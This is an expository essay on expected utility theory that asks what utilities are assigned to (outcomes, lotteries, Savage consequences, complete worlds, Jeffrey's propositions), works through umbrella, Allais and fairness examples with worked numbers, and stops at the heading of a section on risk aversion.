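# What utilities are assigned to, and how far preferences fix them

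## What a statement of utility says

In decision theory, utility is a number that stands for how much an agent values an outcome, or how high she ranks it. Economists, statisticians and philosophers use such numbers to compare options whose results are uncertain. They multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability, add up the products to get the option's expected utility, and rank the options by it. Expected utility theory in its normative form is the view that a rational person picks an option with the highest expected utility. Economists have also used the theory to predict what people will do. It predicts badly in many real-life cases, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, that does not settle whether people ought to choose by it.

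Suppose someone says of a woman planning a long walk, "this outcome has utility 4 for her". The sentence is worded like a measurement, such as "this parcel weighs 4 kilograms", but it is less clear. Anyone who hears about the parcel knows which object the speaker means, what a kilogram is, and how to check the weight. "This outcome" could refer to an event, a whole course of life, or a description of either. The 4 has no unit. And the fact that makes the sentence true might be a feeling the woman would have, a choice she would make, or the goodness of the outcome itself.

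### A walk in doubtful weather

A woman has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this case with two sets of numbers, one of which follows.

| | It rains (0.6) | It does not rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 4 | dry but encumbered: 4 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 2 | dry and unencumbered: 8 |

The columns are states, ways the world might be that she does not control. The rows are acts, the options open to her. Each cell gives the outcome of that act in that state, followed by the outcome's utility. The figures at the top are her credences, which are her degrees of belief in the two states, expressed as probabilities. Given these credences, each act amounts to a lottery, which in this literature means any probability distribution over outcomes. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery with a 0.6 chance of getting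 wet and a 0.4 chance of a dry walk with nothing to carry. She also has preferences, which means she ranks some things above others. She ranks outcomes for their own sake and acts for the outcomes they may lead to.

The expected utility of an act A is then

EU(A) = Σ P(s) · U(A, s)

where the sum runs over the states s, P(s) is her credence in s, and U(A, s) is the utility of the outcome that A yields in s. Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Taking it comes to 4, since she ends up dry and encumbered in either weather. By this rule she should leave the umbrella at home, although she thinks rain the likelier event.

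This form of the formula assumes that an act and a state together determine the outcome, and that her choice has no bearing on which state obtains. The second assumption is safe here because carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. When it fails, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the formula. This dispute is about P, and we can ask what U is without resolving it.

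### Which outcome

"Wet" covers many different situations. A person who gets wet might be soaked or only damp, and might get home to a hot bath or a locked door. The word doesn't specify how much of this detail is part of the outcome.

In *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) defines an outcome, which he calls a "consequence", broadly as "anything that may happen to the person". It can involve money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others, or even the will of God. In his example, a man finds five good eggs already in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The possible results include a five-egg omelet, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and a five-egg omelet with one good egg destroyed. Savage lists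 these as different outcomes, even though the omelet is the same, because the man may care about the washing-up and the waste.

A person's concerns determine how detailed the description of an outcome must be, and ordinary names for outcomes usually aren't detailed enough. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a cold beer, which is good if a waiter brings it to him in the evening but bad if it arrives first thing in the morning or goes to his children. "A cold beer" therefore has no single utility for him until we specify when it arrives and who gets it.

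Describing an outcome too coarsely also affects its utility. Suppose that, if the walker gets wet, there is an even chance that she will run into a colleague, and that being wet has utility 0 for her if the colleague sees her and 4 if no one does. Then the 2 in the table is an average, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4, and it would change if she revised her estimate of how likely the meeting was. This is awkward for a theory on which utilities measure what she values and credences measure what she believes. Bradley lists among the stringent conditions of Savage's theory that the desirability of a consequence must not depend on the person's beliefs or on the state in which the consequence comes about. "Wet" breaks this condition for the walker. We can split it into two outcomes, but the same problem can return for each of them.

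A description of outcomes can also be too detailed. Bradley observes that no real agent can list every feature of every outcome, and that a useful description includes only features that bear on the choice and that the agent can evaluate. He also thinks that the solution to a decision problem should not depend on which adequate description the agent uses. These demands are reasonable, but it is not obvious that a person can always meet them together.

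### What the 4 means

The 4 is not an amount of money. In a 1738 Latin paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considers a very poor man with a lottery ticket that will pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the poor man would not be foolish to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, which is less than its average payout of 10,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The prizes and odds are the same for both men, so the difference must lie in what the ducats are worth to each of them.

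Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility grow as the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair bet at even odds. He will end with 50 or 150. The average of the logarithms of 50 and 150 is the logarithm of √(50 × 150), or about 87, so taking the bet is as good for him as having 87 ducats for certain. He has given up the equivalent of about 13 ducats. A player who starts with 200 and makes the same bet gives up only about 6. Bernoulli admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom. The expected utility formula works with whatever utilities a person has, whether or not they are logarithmic.

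If the 4 is not a quantity of money, perhaps it only marks a place in a ranking. The walker ranks being dry and unencumbered first, dry but encumbered second, and wet last, and the numbers 8, 4 and 2 record that order. A utility that records only an order is called ordinal. The scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz scores 8 and talc 1 because topaz scratches talc and not the other way round, and any other numbers in the same order would do as well. An ordinal utility is enough for choices among certain outcomes, since one only has to take the option with the highest number.

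Knowing the order of the outcomes is not enough under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the umbrella example with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which keep the same order as 8, 4 and 2. With these numbers, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has 5, which reverses the advice. So either expected utility theory gives arbitrary advice or the two sets of numbers describe two different people.

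The two sets of numbers describe different people, even though both people would rank the three outcomes in the same order. Let r be the credence in rain at which the walker is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it. With the first numbers, 2r + 8(1 − r) = 4, so r is 2/3. With the second, 10(1 − r) = 5, so r is 1/2. The first walker leaves the umbrella at home until she is more than two-thirds confident of rain, while the second takes it as soon as she thinks rain is more likely than not. At a credence of 0.6, only the second would take it.

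The expected utility formula therefore needs a cardinal utility, one in which the ratios of differences have a meaning as well as the order. In the first set of numbers, the step from encumbered to unencumbered (8 − 4) is twice the step from wet to encumbered (4 − 2). In the second set, the two steps are equal. Temperatures in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit work the same way, and so do dates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* mention years in the A.D. and Buddhist calendars, which start from different points but give the same answer about which of two reigns was longer. 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, and for the same reason an outcome of utility 4 is not twice as good as one of utility 2. Doubling all the walker's numbers and subtracting 1 gives 15, 7 and 3, and leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged. Because the zero point and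 the unit can be chosen freely, the 4 has meaning only in relation to the numbers for her other outcomes.

### What would make the sentence true

The classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took utility to be pleasure or happiness, so for them the sentence about the walker describes how her afternoon would feel. Most decision theorists today take utility to be a measure of preference. For them the sentence summarizes how she ranks the outcome against other outcomes and against lotteries, including her indifference between a dry, encumbered walk and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of getting wet and a one-third chance of walking dry and free.

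These readings can give different answers about the same person. A father who would die to save his child prefers the outcome in which he dies and the child lives, so that outcome has the higher utility for him in the preference sense. It need not contain more happiness for him, and it cuts short whatever happiness he would have had. Expected utility theory does not require preferences to be selfish, so reading "she maximises her utility" as "she looks after her own welfare" adds a claim about human motives that is not in the mathematics.

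Whether utility can explain a preference also depends on what "utility" means. If it means happiness, then "she prefers to stay dry because it has more utility for her" is an explanation, though it may be false. If utility is a summary of her preferences, the same sentence explains nothing, since staying dry is assigned a higher number because she prefers it.

One reason to give up the more substantial notion is that pleasure may not be the only thing worth wanting. A defender of welfare can widen the notion to include knowledge, friendship and health, but then somebody has to trade these off against one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, there may be no good answer to whether the life of an ascetic monk contains more good than that of a happy libertine, yet a utility function has to assign a number to both lives. On the preference reading, the person whose preferences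 they are makes the trade-off. This is an advantage, but the difficulty remains for someone who has no settled preference between the two lives.

Another reason is evidence, which mattered a great deal to Savage. He held that, loosely, a person prefers one act to another if he would choose it when he had to decide between just those two. He objected to finding out what people prefer by asking them to introspect. His approach has trouble with ties, because a person who is indifferent between two acts will still pick one. Savage considered adding a tiny bonus to one of the acts to see whether it changes the choice, but conceded that this begs the question to some extent, since the experimenter must already know what counts as a small bonus.

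On the preference reading, utilities alone don't show whether an outcome is equally good for two people. If an outcome has utility 10 for Alice and 10 for Bob, it does not follow that it is equally good for both. Alice's numbers come from her preferences and Bob's from his, and no preference connects the two scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares treating the two 10s as equal to equating an A in differential equations with an A in basket weaving. On the happiness reading, the comparison makes sense, though it may be hard to carry out. Anyone who wants to add up utilities across a population needs either that reading or some further argument.

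The philosopher John Broome (1991) takes utility to measure how good outcomes objectively are, whatever the walker herself feels or prefers. On his view, one thing is better than another exactly when a rational person would prefer it. The formula is the same, but the walker could now be wrong about her own utilities, which makes little sense if they only describe what she prefers.

### From Bernoulli to Jeffrey

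In 1738 Bernoulli replaced the money in a gamble with its *emolumentum*, or advantage, and told gamblers to average that instead; he took it for granted that there was such a quantity to average. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, began instead with a person's preferences among gambles in an essay of 1926, and derived both utilities and degrees of belief from them. Bradley credits him with the first axiomatic derivation of expected utility and thinks his treatment in many ways surpasses later ones, but the modern theory does not descend from it. In the 1930s and 1940s economists were rebuilding their subject on preferences alone. According to Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, they seemed to have got rid of measurable utility for good, but John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern brought it back almost at once. Their book on the theory of games (1944) stated conditions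 on preferences among lotteries with known probabilities under which a cardinal utility must exist; the proof followed in the 1947 edition. Savage in 1954 did without the known probabilities. By Bradley's account, he gave the first rigorous derivation of credences and utilities together from conditions on preference alone, and introduced the now standard division into states, acts and consequences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped that division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to handle cases in which the states are not independent of what the agent does, without relying on causal notions. He attached both probability and utility, which he called desirability, to propositions, so that "she takes the umbrella", "it rains" and "she gets wet" are all of one kind and can each have a utility.

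## What kinds of thing have utilities

The table for the umbrella decision assigns utilities to outcomes such as "wet". It assigns none to rain, and the walker works out the utility of taking the umbrella afterwards, as an average. Jeffrey's theory assigns utilities to all three kinds of thing in the same way. The other main theories of expected utility differ over which things have utilities. This choice affects which of the walker's concerns a theory can express, and whether her utilities stay the same when her beliefs change.

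### Prizes and lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a set of prizes and the lotteries over them. The walker's prizes are the three outcomes in her table, and leaving the umbrella is a lottery over two of them. Prizes and lotteries both have utilities, and a lottery can be a prize in another lottery. If she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, she has an even chance of taking it, which has a sure utility of 4, and of leaving it, which is a lottery with a utility of 4.4. The toss therefore has a utility of 4.2.

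This description leaves out the weather. A 0.6 chance of getting wet from rain is the same lottery as a 0.6 chance of getting wet from a garden sprinkler, if the other prize is also the same. The description also leaves out how she gets a prize, unless the modeller includes that in the prize. In *Decision*, a later restatement of his theory, Jeffrey mentions a person who would rather work than steal when either might bring her $1,000 or nothing. If the odds are equal and the prizes are sums of money, working and stealing are the same lottery, so she cannot prefer one to the other. Jeffrey's remedy is to treat $1,000 earned and $1,000 stolen as different results.

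### Consequences kept apart from states

Savage did not assume known probabilities, so he had to include states of the world, such as the weather, in his theory. His states cover what the agent is uncertain about, and his consequences, which form a separate set, cover what she cares about. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, notes that theorists usually take a consequence to be as specific as possible about everything that matters to the agent. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. The agent has credences in sets of states, utilities for consequences, and preferences among acts.

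She ranks only acts, so Savage needs a way to infer from her ranking which of two consequences is better. He uses constant acts. The constant act "wet" leaves her wet whether or not it rains. If she ranks it below the constant act "dry but encumbered", then being wet has the lower utility.

The constant act "wet" is not one of her real options. With two states and three consequences, there are 3 × 3 = 9 functions from states to consequences, and Savage's axioms require her to rank all nine, though she can perform only two. One of the other seven gets her wet if the weather is fine and keeps her dry and unencumbered if it rains. With her numbers it is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, more than either real option. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a more extreme example, an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.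 She might have sensible views about umbrellas and no view about that act, and critics of constant acts base objections on this.

Because Savage separates states from consequences, his theory also leaves out some of her attitudes. She may hope that it doesn't rain, but "it rains" describes a set of states, so it has a credence but no utility. "I take the umbrella" describes an act, so it has no credence, however sure she is that she will take it. Elliott finds it immensely plausible that people have utilities for many propositions that are not among Savage's consequences. If he is right, Savage's utility function describes only part of what a person wants.

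### Small worlds

One of Savage's examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the objection that a swimmer may get cramp and drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely cramp and drowning are.

For example, suppose a swim without cramp has a utility of 10, a swim with cramp that the swimmer survives has −5, and drowning has −1,000. He puts the chance of cramp at 2% and the chance of drowning, given cramp, at 1%. Getting cramp then has a utility of 0.99 × (−5) + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −15, and the swim as a whole has 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−15) = 9.5. If the lifeguard goes home and the swimmer raises his estimate of the chance of drowning, given cramp, to 20%, the utility of cramp falls to −204 and that of the swim to about 5.7. The utility of the swim, the "consequence"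 here, has dropped by more than a third even though his tastes haven't changed.

Savage distinguished the small world, the coarse description someone actually uses to make a decision, from the grand world, which leaves out nothing that matters to them. A consequence in the small world is an act in the grand world, because it leads to different results in different finer states. Its utility is an average of the utilities of those results. The modeller chooses how detailed the description is. Someone deciding between a swim and a film can assign the swim a utility of 9.5 without describing it further, but someone deciding whether to swim after the lifeguard has left should consider the swim's possible results separately.

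Stopping the description too early can change the advice. Suppose the walker has a one-in-four chance of losing her umbrella on a fine day, since people tend to leave umbrellas on buses when the sun comes out, and no chance of losing it in the rain. Suppose also that a dry walk is worth 5 to her if she keeps the umbrella and 1 if she loses it. Then "dry but encumbered" is worth 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 on a fine day, as in the table, but 5 in the rain. Taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6, which beats the 4.4 for leaving it. A modeller who thought only about fine days and wrote 4 in both cells would have told her to leave it at home. A small world is reliable only when each of its consequences has the same average value in every state, and one can't check this without looking at the finer description.

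Savage did not think anyone could always work in the grand world. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore recalls the two proverbs Savage used to explain the difference between small and large worlds, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Always looking before leaping is feasible only in a small world, because a large one has bridges that nobody can cross in advance. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, and complains that modern followers apply it everywhere. The restriction matters because a consequence in Savage's sense is supposed to have a utility that does not depend on belief, and in small worlds such consequences exist only as a working approximation.

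### Whole courses of the world

The alternative is to make outcomes so complete that they leave nothing uncertain. Broome thinks complete possible worlds are plausible candidates. Ramsey had already assigned utilities to such complete courses of the world in *Truth and Probability* (1926). In his theory, "wet" is shorthand for one entire history in which the walker gets wet.

Ramsey measures the utilities of worlds by offering a person gambles such as "world α if p is true, world β if p is false". If α is a complete history, it already settles whether p is true, so p must be a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person. Ramsey calls a proposition ethically neutral when two worlds that differ only in its truth are always equally good for the person. The term has nothing to do with morality. For most people, "a coin tossed in another town lands heads" would be ethically neutral.

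Suppose she prefers α to β, but doesn't care whether she gets α if p and β if not, or β if p and α if not. Writing P for her credence in p and u for utility, we have

P·u(α) + (1 − P)·u(β) = P·u(β) + (1 − P)·u(α)

which rearranges to (2P − 1)(u(α) − u(β)) = 0. The two utilities differ, so P must be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this derivation and then uses such a proposition to compare differences in utility. If she is indifferent between "α if p, δ if not" and "β if p, γ if not", the halves cancel and u(α) − u(β) = u(γ) − u(δ).

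The two walkers ranked the outcomes alike, but their preferences over a single gamble are enough to tell them apart. The first prefers a coin toss between a dry, unencumbered afternoon and a wet one to the certainty of a dry, encumbered afternoon. The second is indifferent between the coin toss and the certainty.

The test fails if she cares about the proposition. Suppose we replace the coin with "the afternoon is cold", and her credence in that is 1/2. A dry, unencumbered walk is worth 8 to her in any temperature, but getting wet is worth 0 on a cold afternoon and 4 on a mild one. "Dry if cold, wet if mild" is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and "wet if cold, dry if mild" is worth only 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. She prefers the first gamble because she dislikes getting wet more when it is cold, but an observer who took the proposition to be neutral would conclude that she thinks a cold afternoon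 is more likely than a mild one.

Ramsey has to make the substantial assumption that every person has at least one ethically neutral proposition of credence 1/2. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, avoids this assumption with a different representation theorem, which is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by utilities of a certain form. A simpler difficulty is that nobody has ever inspected a complete world. The walker can rank "wet" and "dry", but each covers countless worlds, and her ranking presumably reflects some average over them.

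### Propositions, acts included

Jeffrey makes that average the basic rule for the desirability of any proposition A. Take any partition, which is a set of propositions S of which exactly one is true. Then

des(A) = Σ P(S | A) · des(A and S)

where P(S | A) is her credence in S on the supposition that A is true. The swim followed this rule: its value was the average of swimming with and without cramp, weighted by the chance of each given a swim.

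To apply the rule to the umbrella, we also need her credence that she will take it. We assume this credence is 0.5, whatever the weather.

| | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it, rain | 0.3 | 4 |
| Takes it, no rain | 0.2 | 4 |
| Leaves it, rain | 0.3 | 2 |
| Leaves it, no rain | 0.2 | 8 |

"It rains" now has a desirability. Given rain, she is as likely to have the umbrella as not, so its desirability is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. "It doesn't rain" has a desirability of 6, which fits her hope for a fine day. As Jeffrey remarks, a person can prefer a sunny tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she can't affect the weather.

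"I stay dry" is vaguer, since it is true in three of the four cases. Her credences in those cases add up to 0.7, so its desirability is (0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 8) / 0.7, or about 5.1. If she becomes 90% sure that she will take the umbrella, its desirability falls to about 4.2, because staying dry now almost certainly means carrying it. This change would be a sign of a badly described consequence in Savage's theory, but it is normal in Jeffrey's, where the desirability of any proposition that leaves open something she cares about can change in this way.

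The weights have to be conditional on A, as Schwarz shows in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* with the example of a picnic that may take place in Alder, Buckeye or Cedar Park. Suppose the three locations have utilities of 10, 6 and 2, and credences of 9%, 1% and 90%. Learning that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye is excellent news, with a utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Using the unconditional credences as weights would give 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 6 = 0.96, which is below the utility of Cedar Park, merely because a picnic in Alder or Buckeye was unlikely.

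Averaging also allows someone to prefer A to B and yet prefer A's falsity to B's. Jeffrey's example is a person who prefers death to dishonour and intends to kill himself if dishonoured. A is "I am dead tomorrow" and B is "I am dishonoured today". He gives credence 0.33 to both being true, 0.33 to death alone, 0.01 to dishonour alone and 0.33 to neither, with desirabilities of 0, 1, −100 and 10. Death then has an average desirability of 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, but not being dead has 6.8 and not being dishonoured only 5.5. Learning that he will be alive tomorrow would make dishonour very unlikely, while learning that he isn't dishonoured would still leave him an even chance of dying.

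Acts are propositions too. "I leave the umbrella" has desirability 4.4, the same as its expected utility in the original table. Schwarz shows that the two are equal whenever the states are independent of the act, because P(S | A) is then P(S). When the states aren't independent of the act, many philosophers think Jeffrey's formula gives bad advice. Broome allows that this may be a sound objection to the formula as a theory of decision, but holds that it doesn't undermine the formula as a theory of how good things are. The second use is the one that matters for saying what has a utility.

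Broome also explains that Jeffrey saw the main advantage of his approach as letting people rank prospects without imagining a world with different causes. The other theories build gambles by pairing any result with any state, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, even though no coin controls the weather. Jeffrey combines propositions only with "or", so a person ranking "It is fine or it rains" uses the chances she actually assigns to each.

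But she then needs credences about her own acts. The figure of 3 for rain depended on how likely she was to take the umbrella, and some philosophers, including Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, deny that a person can have such a credence while still deciding. Elliott argues that she can. His view seems more natural here, since people do predict their own choices, and someone who always ends up taking the umbrella presumably knows it.

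In *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, Mongin and Baccelli (2020) agree that Savage's states, consequences and acts don't match the ordinary meanings of these words, but they doubt that it helps to use one kind of object for all three. They think a solution would have to keep the three distinct, and that "to blur their differences" only hides the problem. Their objection has some force in the umbrella example, because the averaging rule treats "it rains" and "I take it" exactly alike, and we have to add separately that only the second is up to her.

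### Whether there need be worlds underneath

Jeffrey's formula works with or without complete worlds. In *Decision* he starts with them. A function u gives each world a utility, and the desirability of a proposition A is the expectation of u given A. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for the theory in 1966, started with propositions alone and required that any proposition can be divided further. His system therefore excludes single complete worlds, because a complete world would be a proposition that can't be divided.

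In Bolker's version, then, every utility depends on belief, however fine the description. Broome points out that this is a problem in social choice for economists who want a planner to respect what people want without deferring to their mistaken beliefs about probabilities. The planner needs outcomes that people value independently of those beliefs, and Bolker's system contains none. Mongin and Baccelli observe that Bolker's axioms also require a positive credence in every proposition except the contradiction, so a walker who is certain that it won't snow cannot have "it snows" among her propositions.

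Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) argues for a theory of utility without worlds. It rejects a view he calls reductive utility, in which a rational agent's utility is a computable function of worlds, and worlds are complete physical configurations of the universe. A program could read a description of a world and calculate its utility as precisely as we like. On this view, someone who cares about beauty would need a utility function that can detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski finds it more realistic that people have expectations about things they can think of, including tables and chairs as well as quarks, and revise those expectations as they learn more.

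In his example, an agent gets 10 if it ever pushes a button, no matter how late, and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string of digits, with 0 for each day without a push and 1 for the day of the push. The preference is easy to understand, but no program can compute its utility. Suppose a program is given an endless string of zeros and must compute the utility to within 1. If it ever stops, it has read only a finite number of digits, say the first thousand, and must print something near −10. But it would print the same answer for a history with a push on day 1,001, whose utility is 10.

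An agent with Jeffrey's kind of utilities needs only a credence that it will ever push, which it can revise daily, and doesn't need to evaluate whole histories. Suppose it starts with credence 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will push on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. At the start its prospects are worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0. After one day without a push, its credence that it ever will is 1/3, and its prospects are worth −3.3. After two days they are worth −6, and after three about −7.8. Pushing at once is worth 10, so this agent would push at once, as Demski says.

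Demski doesn't claim to have solved the problem of procrastination. The problem is harder if waiting brings a real benefit. Suppose pushing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, and never pushing it is still worth −10. Each day is then slightly better than the one before, so there is no best day to push. Demski proposes that the agent's expectations follow logical induction, a method for assigning credences to mathematical and other claims so that no simple betting strategy can exploit them forever. He concedes that such an agent could keep expecting to push the button and never do it.

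In a review beneath the post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that it is wrong to define what people care about in terms of quarks or fields. But she thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution until someone specifies the language of the propositions and how their desirabilities change with observation. She also thinks the framework is unnecessary, because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles the problem and keeps a utility function. As for the button, she isn't convinced that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and she doubts that moving to propositions makes them manageable.

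Her counterexample changes only the agent's beliefs. At the beginning of time, chance picks a random computer program, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. This is easy to simulate by tossing coins to pick a program and then running it. But the agent's credence that the button ever goes down is now the probability that a random program halts. This probability is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The agent's prospects at the start are worth 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω), which it cannot compute either. Demski's example worked because he chose beliefs that made the sums easy, and Kosoy asks how often that will happen.

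Demski later wrote that he had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". He had meant that both beliefs and utilities can attach to propositions without worlds, and that an uncomputable function on worlds looks less strange to someone who starts from expectations about propositions. He credits most of this to Jeffrey. Kosoy's example weakens the hope that expectations will be computable where the function on worlds is not. But it doesn't affect Bolker's theorem, which is enough to show that utilities can be coherent without being based on complete worlds.

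## Describing outcomes more finely to save expected utility

The walker's "wet" had no fixed utility until we split it into getting wet in front of a colleague and getting wet unseen. Many philosophers use the same step, called redescription, to defend expected utility theory against counterexamples. These are sets of preferences that seem reasonable but break one of the theory's axioms, so that no utilities for the listed outcomes could produce them. The defender looks for something the person cares about that the list leaves out, splits the outcomes by whether they have that feature, and gives the new outcomes separate utilities. If the preferences now fit the expected utility formula, they no longer conflict with the axiom.

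### The Allais urn

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953, with prizes of up to 500 million francs. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version with smaller sums, in which someone draws a ball at random from an urn holding 80 red balls, 19 green balls and 1 blue ball.

| | Red (0.80) | Green (0.19) | Blue (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
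| B | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| C | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| D | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

A person chooses between A and B and then, separately, between C and D. Many people choose B because the prize is bigger and the chance of winning is nearly the same (19% against 20%). Many of them also choose C, which pays £1000 whatever happens, while D has a small chance of paying nothing.

These preferences can't both maximise expected utility. Preferring B to A requires

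0.8·u(0) + 0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.8·u(0) + 0.2·u(1000)

and preferring C to D requires

u(1000) > 0.8·u(1000) + 0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0).

If we subtract the term for red from both sides of each line, the first implies that 0.19·u(1200) + 0.01·u(0) is greater than 0.2·u(1000), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utilities for the three sums of money satisfy both.

Under Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts should depend only on the states in which their consequences differ. A and B pay the same on red, and so do C and D, so only green and blue should matter. On those two colors, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers B to A should prefer D to C.

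One response is that choosing B and C is a mistake. Allais disagreed. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, uses the debates of the time to argue that Allais was describing the "rational man", and that economists only later came to treat the case mainly as evidence about how people behave. Those who find the two choices reasonable but want to keep the axiom can redescribe the outcomes.

Suppose £0, £1000 and £1200 have utilities 0, 10 and 11. Then A is worth 2, B 2.09, C 10 and D 10.09, and the theory recommends B and D. But consider someone who chooses D and sees the blue ball. She had a 99% chance of at least £1000 and she has nothing, so she will probably feel frustrated. Someone who chooses B and sees the blue ball had an 81% chance of nothing all along, and will mind much less. "£0" therefore covers two outcomes. If the frustration after D costs f units, D is worth

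10.09 − 0.01f

which is below 10 whenever f is greater than 9. Any cost above 9 units makes C better than D. The milder frustration after B can cost something too, and B still beats A as long as that cost stays below 9.

Having £1000 rather than nothing is worth 10 units, so a frustration of nine units has to be almost as bad as losing the £1000. It must be this large because it happens only one time in a hundred. The threshold also depends on the utilities we started with. If £1200 had a utility of 10.6, B would still beat A before we counted the frustration, but 1.4 units of frustration would be enough to change that.

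Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that the usual redescription of the Allais case is incomplete, because a person prone to regret will also feel it in other outcomes. If she takes C and the ball is green, she has missed the chance of £1200. If regret lowers the utility of that outcome by 1 unit, the value of C falls to 9.81, and the frustration after D must then lower utility by more than 28 units.

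The defender must also choose the right feeling. Regret compares what a person got with what the other option would have paid on the same ball. On blue, D pays nothing where C would have paid £1000, and B pays nothing where A would have paid £1000, so regret should be the same after D as after B and can't distinguish the two outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin find the same problem in formal theories of regret that compare options state by state. Disappointment works better, because it compares what the person got with what the same option would have paid on other balls. A blue ball leaves her £1028 below the average payout of D, but only £228 below that of B.

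We can apply this to the whole table by subtracting 0.003 units for every pound by which an outcome falls short of its option's average. A is then worth 1.52, B about 1.54, C 10 and D about 9.99, which gives the preferences Allais described. Only a narrow range of penalties gives this result. At 0.002 units per pound, D is again worth more than C, and at 0.004, A is worth more than B.

### A coin toss and a polite guest

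The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather give it to Ben than to Abbie, but she would most like to toss a fair coin for it. If the outcomes are just "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", with utilities of, say, 9 and 10, the coin toss has an expected utility of 9.5. No other utilities would rank the toss first, because the average of two numbers can't be greater than both.

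She prefers the toss because it is fair. We can therefore separate "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" from "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him", and do the same for Abbie. If fairness adds k units to each child's winning the toss, the toss is worth 9.5 + k, so it ranks first if k is above 0.5. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls it absurd to claim that a rational person cannot value fairness, and this seems right. Appealing to fairness is also easier to accept than appealing to frustration after D, since half a unit is a modest amount and the mother would readily give fairness as her reason. It doesn't require anyone to feel anything, because the two outcomes differ in how the treat was handed out even if the children never learn how she decided.

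The next case involves no chance. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl if there are several, but leaves it if it is the last. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes the medium piece of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. Her choices violate the contraction property, a very basic condition which requires that something chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. Even an ordinal utility can't describe her, because she ranks medium above small in the first choice and small above medium in the second.

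She is avoiding the largest piece on the plate. Suppose the pieces have utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for their size, and taking the largest one on the plate subtracts 1.5. With all three pieces there, they are worth 1, 2 and 1.5 to her, so she takes the medium one. With only the small and medium pieces, they are worth 1 and 0.5, so she takes the small one. "The medium piece" covered two different outcomes, getting a middling piece and getting the biggest piece. The apple can be split in the same way, into the last apple and one of several.

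In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. "Tea" was too coarse a description, as "wet" was, because it covered both tea in a respectable house and tea in a house where people take cocaine. She learns from the second offer which of these she would get. She would have to revise her estimate of how pleasant the visit would be even if she had no rule about manners.

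### Three things called risk aversion

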